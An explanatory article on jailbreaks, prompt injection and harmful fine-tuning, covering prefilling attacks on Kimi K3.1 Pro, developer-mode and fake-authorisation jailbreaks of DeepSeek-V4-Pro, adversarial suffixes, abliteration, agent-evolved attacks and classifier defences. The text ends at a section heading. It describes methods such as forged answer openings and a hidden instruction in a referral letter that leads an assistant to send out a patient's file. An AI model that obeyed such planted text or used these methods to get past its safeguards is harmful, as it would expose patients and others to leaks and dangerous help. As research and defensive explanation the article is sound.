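# Jailbreaks, Prompt Injection and Harmful Fine-Tuning of Language Models

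## How models learn to refuse, and three ways to attack them

Jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful fine-tuning are attacks that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do things that their developers or the organisations running them meant to prevent. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that the model should only process, such as an email or a web page. Harmful fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training. These attacks can make a chatbot give a bad answer, and they can also make an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a mailbox or a browser, send, delete or buy things.

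The example is an invented hospital with an assistant that runs on a language model. Patients ask it questions, and doctors use it to summarise referral letters, look up records and send messages.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token i in its vocabulary the model produces a score, zᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

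P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. T is the temperature. When T is near zero, the software almost always draws the highest-scoring token; at higher values, it draws unlikely tokens more often. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

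The scores depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. In the main training run, the developer takes a vast amount of text and adjusts the parameters step by step so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This procedure treats a recipe for poison the same way as a recipe for soup. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that a model without further training of the right kind would answer malicious questions as fully and directly as harmless ones.

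Models learn to refuse during safety training. Developers usually begin by training the model further on example conversations that answer dangerous requests with refusals. They then generate several answers to the same request, have people or another model pick the better ones, and adjust the parameters to make similar answers more likely. They can also train the model on known attacks. A 2023 account of how OpenAI built ChatGPT, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, describes using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to the training data.

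After this training, when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the tokens that open a refusal are far more probable than those that open an answer. Much of the chemistry the model learned in its main training run remains in its parameters, and the refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the reply, as the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro will show. Many companies add classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones.

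### One sequence of tokens

The hospital gives its assistant standing instructions, called the system prompt, to help with appointments, never give patients doses for controlled drugs, and never show anyone another patient's records. When a doctor asks for a summary of a referral letter, the software joins the system prompt, the doctor's message and the letter into one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins and which role it belongs to.

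These markers are meant to indicate which text takes priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order, in which the system prompt takes priority over the user's message, and the model may use information from tool output but must never follow instructions in it. Developers train models to keep to this order, but this is a learned tendency, like refusal, and the model computes its next token from the whole sequence at once.

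Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website pastes a visitor's name into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. They prevent it by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wished for the same separation in language models. Seven months later he wrote that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

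Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes much the same view. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be eliminated as completely as SQL injection can be. The NCSC's own guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to manage a risk that no product will fully remove.

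To look for this confusion inside the models, Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained it on identical web passages placed inside different role markers, so it could not learn from style. In a harmless conversation about gardening, the style of the text affected the estimated roles more than the markers did. The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at an average of 85% with the correct markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was inside the markers for a user's message.

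That detailed study used one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the pattern in other models too. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks' success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

### Three attacks on the hospital's assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much of a sedative would knock out another person without their noticing, and the assistant refuses. The user then says it's for a scene in a novel, asks for realism, and eventually gets a figure. This is a jailbreak. The attacker is the user, who controls only the messages, and the likely victim is someone outside the conversation. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 272 studies on prompt security and found a wide range of methods. Some attacks reword or encode the request, some conceal its purpose, and some spread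 it over many harmless-looking turns. Others use a program to search for wording that works. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on a whole class of forbidden requests instead of just one.

Now suppose the user is an honest doctor who asks the assistant for a summary of a referral letter. The letter includes a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to send the patient's file to an outside address. The assistant processes the line along with the rest of the letter and sends the file. This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker controls only a document and may never have touched the hospital's system. The doctor unknowingly triggers the attack, and the patient and the hospital are harmed. Researchers call the injection indirect when the instruction arrives in material such as a letter, an email or a web page. The damage depends on what the assistant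 can do. The NCSC advises designers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

Harmful fine-tuning happens before anyone asks the model a question. The company that supplies the assistant retrains it on several years of the hospital's records so that it learns the local forms and abbreviations. Some of the records contain wrong doses. A clerk may have mistyped them, or someone may have planted them, which would make it data poisoning. A nurse who later asks a straightforward question gets a wrong dose, and a patient takes it. Nobody has to trick the model then, because the fault is in its parameters.

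An attacker can use the same route to remove refusals on purpose. This takes more control than prompting does, and Hong and colleagues warn that it is a separate threat, not just a stronger form of prompting, and that it may make the model worse at ordinary tasks. That control is easy to get with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. With a closed model, the attacker needs a developer that accepts training examples from customers, or access to some part of the supply chain.

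### Where the names come from

"Jailbreaking" meant removing a phone maker's restrictions before people applied the word to chatbots, as Physea Labs' *What is an LLM jailbreak* points out. By March 2023 journalists were using it for tricks that made ChatGPT misbehave.

On 3 May 2022 the security company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI, calling it "command injection", according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" might work on services that ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. The phrase spread only in September, after Riley Goodside published an example. He had asked GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that contained an instruction to ignore its directions and produce a taunt, and GPT-3 produced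 the taunt. Willison proposed the name the next day, by analogy with SQL injection, and later credited @himbodhisattva with coining it four months earlier.

Many writers now use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, or treat one as a type of the other. NIST, the US standards agency, for instance, classified jailbreaking as a type of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. In Willison's (2024) definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks a model's safety filters, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. He argues that the word "injection" makes no sense unless the application combines the two.

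From here on, "jailbreak" means getting past a model's safeguards by prompting, normally by the user, and "prompt injection" means that a model treats text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. One attack can combine the two. A planted instruction to email a file breaks no safety rule in itself, since sending files is part of the assistant's job, but a planted instruction to write malicious code would also have to overcome the model's refusals.

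### Measuring whether an attack works

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, but they calculate it in two ways. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, divides the number of rule-breaking answers by the number of answers evaluated. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), most jailbreak studies instead calculate the share of harmful requests that succeed. A request counts as a success if any one of several attempts produces a harmful answer, so more attempts can raise the rate even if the attack is no better.

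An attack's success rate also needs a baseline, because some models answer harmful requests without any attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests. Another language model scored the answers. On one of the models, Vicuna, 24% of the plain requests succeeded, compared with 34% when an attack appended a computer-generated string of characters.

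Some of the requests used to test models are not clearly harmful. In one widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about tips for using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activity.

Somebody, or something, must then decide which answers count. Human judges are slow, so most studies automate the work. The crudest method searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and records a success if it finds none. Other studies use a classifier that its makers trained on labelled answers, or give a second language model written criteria and ask it for a score. Nguyen and colleagues applied all three methods to an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. Over 150 combinations of request and model,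 the results were:

| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model with written criteria | 4 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of eight in the top row and last in the bottom row. This was partly because, in 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers the researchers inspected, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such a translation isn't a refusal, but it doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

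Judges also disagree when their criteria sound alike. Huang and colleagues had people label 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, and ran eight published judging methods on them. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%, and it overstates how well some judges did. One scored 78% without recognising a single true success, which was possible because nearly four in five of the answers were failures. The paper's own method reached 97%, but the test labels follow the definition of success that the method was designed to apply, which is a complete answer to the original question.

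A judge's mistakes can also create a difference between two models where none exists. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46% and the model looks safer than the first even though it isn't.

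A low attack success rate may even be a sign that a model is less capable. Hong and colleagues found that, on 20.3% of prompts, five small open-weight models answered a harmful request in its plain form but failed to give a harmful answer once an attack had disguised it. The figure for six commercial models was 4.2%. Some of the disguises were too hard for the small models to follow.

### Trying again

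An attacker seldom has to stop at one attempt. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after a hundred and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. A 2023 paper had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. It drew 392 answers per request with its own method and kept the most promising one, but drew only one answer with the rival.

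Repeating a request can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, in its original wording. The model refused all of them when asked once. When asked 100 times at an ordinary temperature, it gave at least one successful answer to half of the requests according to the language-model judge, and to about 42% according to the researchers' own informal reading. The figure was 100% when they searched for refusal phrases, because some answers were gibberish that contained no refusal. An old, small model is a poor guide to current commercial systems, but the experiment shows that a model can refuse a request once and still answer it on another try.

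The formula is inaccurate when its assumptions are false. Requests differ in difficulty. If half of them succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1% per try, but after a hundred tries at each, the attacker has broken about 43% of them, not 63%. At a temperature of zero, the model tends to repeat its answer, so asking again gains almost nothing. Within one conversation, earlier refusals stay in the token sequence and influence later answers. An attacker who learns from each failure and changes the wording can do better than the formula predicts, while a company that notices the attempts can stop them by closing the account. The judge's errors also accumulate. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it has the same 63% chance of reporting at least one success in a hundred tries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

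## Kimi K3.1 Pro: refusals that depend on the first words of an answer

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Because the released version kept most of the skill, protection against misuse depended heavily on its refusals.

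On 9 November, FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The researchers asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer themselves. They used the same short opening every time, and it worked in every threat domain they tested, which makes it a universal jailbreak.

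Researchers call this technique prefilling. In an ordinary chat app, the user writes one turn and the model writes the next. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the software, so they can put any tokens at the start of the model's turn. Some companies also let customers do this over the internet. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, describes prefilling as a legitimate feature for controlling the format of an answer. A programmer who needs a table can write its first line and let the model fill in the rest.

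### The same contrast in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI had found much the same thing six months earlier in another Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked all of them when they asked directly. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own online service:

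| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending that the model is in a developer test mode | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Inventing a user with special authorisation | User's message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Starting the answer with a fake safety check that rates the request as safe | User's message, system prompt and start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

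Someone had already posted the fifteen-minute attack on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without changes. Prefilling took the longest to prepare and worked no better than the other two attacks, so DeepSeek's refusals had more than one weakness.

Both models would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with plain requests. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences and concluded that refusing plain harmful requests doesn't make a model robust to jailbreaks. They recommended measuring the two separately.

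How much an attacker gains also depends on what the model can do. NIST's AI centre and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at exploiting flaws, according to Moonshot's own figures, and it refuses direct requests, so an attacker gains more from jailbreaking it than from jailbreaking K3.

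### Why the opening matters

A language model computes each token from the request and whatever part of the answer already exists. Given a request x, it normally draws the first token of its answer from P(· | x). An attacker can change this distribution, without altering the request or the model's parameters, by fixing the first k tokens of the answer, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ. The model then draws the next token from P(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ).

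Take the earlier request for a dose of sedative that another person wouldn't notice. Suppose that only two tokens can begin the answer, "Sorry" with a score of 8 and "Sure" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1,

P(Sure) = e² / (e⁸ + e²) ≈ 0.0025

Suppose also that after "Sure" the model either carries on with the answer, with a score of 5, or turns back, with a score of 1. The probability that it carries on is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹), or about 0.98. The probability of a harmful answer is the product of the two:

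P(harmful answer) = P(Sure) × P(carries on | Sure) ≈ 0.0025 × 0.98

That is about one in 400. The model in this example looks safe because it is unlikely to begin its answer with "Sure". If an attacker writes that word for it, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability rises to 98%.

Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusals in real models depend on the first words of an answer. They found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. Text that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal anyway, so training gains little by changing the later tokens. The usual training examples also refuse from the first word, so a model trained only on those is not trained to stop halfway through a harmful answer.

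In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a broader explanation with two causes. One is that a model's training objectives compete. Developers train a model to continue text coherently and follow instructions, but also to refuse some requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict. Prefilling does this because a refusal would contradict the words before it. The invented user with special authorisation does it too, because refusing would mean disobeying the system prompt.

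The other cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. A model learns to read program code, rare languages and odd formats in its main training run, but the examples that teach it to refuse may be mostly plain requests in ordinary English. Luo and Han (2026) provide a measure of this gap in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They gave attackers 36 tries at each of 100 harmful goals and counted a goal as reached if any try succeeded. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a harmful answer for 8 of the goals when the requests were plain and for 97 when they were disguised as a code-completion task. More ability can make this worse, since a model has to understand a disguised request to answer it, and the small models in Hong and colleagues' tests sometimes failed to understand.

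The largest test of prefilling partly supports the idea of shallow safety training. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models, with five versions of each opening for every request. The 179 requests mostly concerned weapons of mass destruction. Two judge models scored the answers without seeing the openings, and an attack counted as successful only if both rated the answer as strong, practical help. The researchers also sent each plain request 115 times, so that prefilling wouldn't look more effective merely because it had more tries.

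On most of the large recent models, the best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% to over 90% of requests. Trying all 23 kinds raised the success rate to nearly 100% for almost every model. Larger models within a family were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

Whether an agreeable opening works also depends on what it says about the request and about whether an answer is permitted. A general offer to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average across six recent models, so these models often refuse even after an agreeable first sentence. An offer that named the topic of the request succeeded on 47.1%, and text that imitated an internal system message succeeded on 73.7%.

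### The signal for refusal inside the model

Researchers can also watch a refusal weaken inside the model. At each token, every layer of a model produces thousands of numbers, which together define a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) calculated the direction from the average point for harmless requests to the average point for harmful ones. The model largely stopped refusing when they removed the part of its activity that lay along this direction, and it refused harmless requests when they added more.

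Hobbyists use this finding to edit the weights of open models so that they no longer refuse, a procedure called abliteration. Struppek and colleagues tested three such models with plain requests, without prefilling. The edited version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave harmful help on 98.3% of requests. The other two, from the Qwen3-Next family, did so on 91.6% and 78.2%.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked the refusal signal token by token during a prefill attack. They used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words from its vocabulary. They measured refusal by how strongly the activity pointed towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and harmfulness by how strongly it pointed towards words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They compared both signals with their usual levels on 500 harmless prompts.

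Just before the forced opening, the two signals were typically stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Both weakened as the model processed the opening. By the end of it, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of a harmless request. The harmfulness signal was still above that level when the model began to comply, and it remained detectable as the model wrote its answer. Attacks that failed showed a stronger refusal signal during the answer.

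This makes it unlikely that prefilling works by hiding what the request is about. Yang and colleagues tried to restore refusal by adding a fixed amount of the refusal direction, following Arditi's method. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, this lowered the success rate of a short prefill on one set of requests only from 65% to 56%. It also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous from 7.6% to 60.8%. On another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, it made the attack more successful.

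A single direction worked much better when they adjusted the amount to the request and to how far the signal had fallen. With that rule and settings tuned separately for each model, short prefills succeeded on at most 4.8% of requests across four models. The simple method's weakness apparently came more from using a fixed amount than from the direction.

### Making the model write the opening

Someone who can only type into a chat window can't prefill anything. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found a way to make the model produce the opening on its own. They added a string of tokens, a suffix, to the end of the request, and had a program search for the suffix that made a chosen agreeable opening most likely. The search minimises

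L = −log p(chosen opening | request + suffix)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so L is a sum with one term for each token. In the toy example, the opening is the single token "Sure", which has a probability of 0.0025, so L is about 6.0. A suffix that raised the probability to 0.5 would lower L to 0.69, and half of all attempts would then begin with "Sure".

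The program needs the weights of some model to do this. It uses them to compute a gradient, which estimates how L would change if a different token stood at each position of the suffix. It then tries a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. Zou and colleagues made the jailbreak universal by searching for a suffix that works on many requests at once. Some of their suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights they didn't have.

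That transfer has become much less reliable. Luo and Han tested the 2023 method on six models along with plain requests. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful goals for which at least one try succeeded:

| Request and number of tries | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 5 tries | 58 | 4 | 16 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain, 15 tries | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
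| Plain, 36 tries | 94 | 9 | 26 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| Plain, 80 tries | 98 | 9 | 27 | 67 | 11 | 9 |
| With suffix, 15 tries | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |

With 15 tries each, the suffix raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 56% to 99%. On GPT-4o it added only eight percentage points, and on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, it did slightly worse than the plain request. A later attack of the same general type reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9% on GPT-4o.

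Old jailbreaks can fail on one company's models and still work on another's. In the same tests, two well-known prompts that give the model an unrestricted persona or a fake developer mode succeeded at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han attribute this to modern safety training against such personas. FAR.AI's fifteen-minute attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 also used a fake developer mode, and it worked every time.

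### More tries, and agents that invent attacks

The rows for plain requests also show how much an attacker gains from repetition. On Vicuna, an old model with weak safety training, nearly every request succeeded within 80 tries. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose only from 7% after five tries to 11% after 80. It would have reached 69% if the requests had all been equally difficult, but their difficulty varied widely, so repeating them in the same words soon stopped helping.

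Changing the words of a request helps an attacker more. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a program alter each request at random, such as by scrambling letters or switching capitals, and send new versions until one worked. The success rate kept rising as the number of versions grew into the thousands. A deliberate disguise needs far fewer tries. In Luo and Han's tests, embedding the request in a larger structured task succeeded on 98% of goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 tries per goal.

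Until recently, people invented these methods and used computers only to search for effective prompts within each one. In 2026, AI agents began to write the attack algorithms. The Claudini system uses a coding agent to modify existing attack programs and combine parts of them. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs that an agent could run and rewrite. RedDarwin's agent was Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model in FAR.AI's test.

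The agent ran each attack on four models, read the full record of successes and failures, changed the program and tried again. It also merged pairs of attacks and proposed new ones. A new version stayed in the collection only if it beat the attacks it came from, or similar existing ones. The system favoured merging attacks whose earlier offspring had done well, even if the attacks themselves were mediocre.

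This improved 44 of the 47 original methods and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. An attack that replaced words with emoji went from 0.5% to 60.5%. Ma and colleagues then froze the collection and tried a selection of the best attacks on new requests. On three models that the agent had never attacked, the selected new versions averaged 64.6%, compared with 37.5% for the best of the originals. Individual attacks varied a lot in how well they worked. One succeeded 96.5% of the time during development but only 12% of the time on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

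An attacker with a large collection of attacks can switch when one fails. In a final test, coding agents could choose among the attacks and send the target model up to ten queries per request. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave harmful answers to all 50 requests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 80%.

Differences between the tests may explain why the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to contradict FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reports no universal jailbreak for that model below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI was looking for a reliable way to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whereas the agents could use a different trick for every request. The agents' requests came from a set that also covers disinformation, hate speech and illegal goods, which a company may guard less closely than biological weapons.

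### Whether the answers are any use

A model that has stopped refusing may still give a vague or wrong answer. Souly and colleagues (2024) called these cases "empty jailbreaks" and built StrongREJECT, a test that scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. They found that attacks that got past refusals tended to make the model less capable, a loss other researchers call the "jailbreak tax".

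It is hard to measure how an attack affects a model's accuracy on dangerous questions, because few people can check the answers and nobody should try them out. Researchers therefore use harmless problems with known solutions and compare the model's accuracy with and without the attack. Struppek and colleagues did this for prefilling, using 500 mathematics problems and a set of difficult science questions.

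Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the result depended on whether the model could still do this. On gpt-oss-120b, the general openings worked well only when the attacker left the reasoning stage empty. Accuracy on the mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, then fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. The researchers later wrote an opening for this model that imitated its usual safety check and concluded that the request was fine. It succeeded on 92.2% of harmful requests and reduced accuracy in mathematics by only 4.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy with most kinds of opening.

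In FAR.AI's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. The jailbreak tax therefore depends on the attack, and an attacker can look for one that barely reduces the model's ability. The tax may also matter less than the mathematics scores suggest, because many dangerous requests depend more on recalling facts than on long reasoning.

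Prefilling doesn't always produce better answers than abliteration. Struppek and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare answers from prefilled and abliterated models. For gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled answers in 86.9% of cases. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it chose the abliterated answers in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases, mostly because the prefilled ones had less detail. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, and most of their requests were general questions that needed little specialist reasoning. High success rates on such questions are good evidence that the refusals failed, but weaker evidence that a novice could use the answers to build a weapon.

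### Attempts at a repair

The most direct response to shallow safety training is to make it deeper. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal, which made it harder to attack by prefilling. In the toy example, this makes the model more likely to switch to a refusal after "Sure". If it has a 20% chance of switching at every sentence, only about 1% of harmful answers will reach twenty sentences, but about half will reach three, which is enough for some harmful requests.

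Reasoning before answering gives a model another chance to refuse, which has helped in some cases. When Struppek and colleagues placed their general openings inside the reasoning stage of gpt-oss-120b, the model rejected most requests. Even trying all 23 kinds of opening succeeded on only 25% of requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking was also harder to break than most models.

The protection disappeared when the attacker skipped the reasoning stage or imitated it. With an empty reasoning stage, the success rate on gpt-oss rose to at least 99%. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, an opening that copied the model's own way of reasoning about harm succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 percentage points more than the best general opening. Cutting the reasoning short afterwards raised this to 83.8%. Several other models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning before refusing in the final answer. Anyone who runs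 the model can read those instructions despite the refusal.

Yang and colleagues tried to keep the refusal signal from fading in the first place. Their defence, J-Anchor, measures the refusal and harmfulness signals just before the answer begins and sets a target for refusal:

target = ρ × the larger of the two signals

Here ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. The signals are measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. If ρ is 3 and the larger signal is 2, the target is 6. If the refusal signal later drops to 1, the defence adds the missing 5. The defence leaves a request alone if neither signal stood out at the start.

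On three small models, J-Anchor cut the success rate of short prefills from between 54% and 89% to at most 3.8%, and that of 500-token prefills from between 83% and 94% to at most 2.5%. It worked less well on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of the 500-token prefills still succeeded on one set of requests. The models also refused slightly more harmless questions. On Qwen3.5-4B, for example, refusals on one set of safe prompts rose from 11.7% to 17%.

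The test also included pushing the activity in random directions, to check whether the refusal direction was responsible. On three of the four models, many attacks still succeeded with random pushes. On Gemma 4, random pushes worked almost as well as J-Anchor, so the good result on that model is weak evidence that the refusal direction in particular was responsible.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use such a defence, put classifiers around the model (as with Claude Fable 5, discussed later), and stop customers from writing the start of an answer, which is called prefilling. A ban on prefilling would have blocked one of FAR.AI's three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two didn't need prefilling, and the one with a 100% success rate needed only an ordinary message.

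None of these measures constrains someone who has downloaded the weights. That person chooses the software that runs the model, and can prefill its answers, leave out the defence or remove the refusals by retraining. Moonshot can train a later version of Kimi to recover from a forced opening, but it can't change the copies of K3.1 Pro that people already have.

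## Claude Fable 5: the jailbreak that led to a model's suspension

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its models. Customers use Claude through servers where Anthropic can check every request and answer, change those checks at any time, and withdraw a model after its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, shut it off for everyone on 12 June after the US government learned of a jailbreak, and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the jailbreak could help an attacker and had no common scale for measuring it.

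### Checks on requests and answers

A classifier gives a piece of text a score, such as an estimated probability that it is dangerous, and the software blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer while the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. An attacker who defeats the model's refusals, for example by making it begin its answer with agreement, still has to get the dangerous text past the output classifier.

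Two checks help most when they make different mistakes. If the input classifier misses 10% of dangerous requests and the output classifier independently misses 10% of the answers to them, only 1% get past both. But an attacker can look for a weakness in each layer. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a guarded model that stopped three known attacks on a set of catastrophic requests. They then developed an attack on each layer in turn, and the combined attack succeeded on 71% of the requests.

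Most of the requests a classifier blocks are harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose hospital assistants receive a million requests, of which 100 come from people planning to poison someone. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will block 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones from doctors, pharmacists and patients, so about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless.

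A company can lower the threshold to catch more dangerous requests, but this also causes more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also stops weak jailbreaks. Suppose dangerous requests score above 0.8 and a disguise lowers any score by 0.2. If the threshold is 0.8, a dangerous request that scores 0.9 drops to 0.7 and gets through. If the threshold is 0.5, the same request is still blocked, and the disguise lets through only requests that originally scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which are probably harmless. A disguise that lowers scores by 0.5 would get the dangerous request past both thresholds.

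Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get. A minor one frees requests inside the safety margin, a narrow harmful one frees a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one frees a whole class of them. In a later post, Anthropic listed what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to do with four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
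| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a client's network to test it, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block until Anthropic can tell who is authorised |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The same request can belong in different rows depending on who sends it. A hospital's security team and someone trying to steal its records might both ask how to break into the same server, and the classifier has little besides the text to tell them apart.

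### The 2025 classifiers and what they cost

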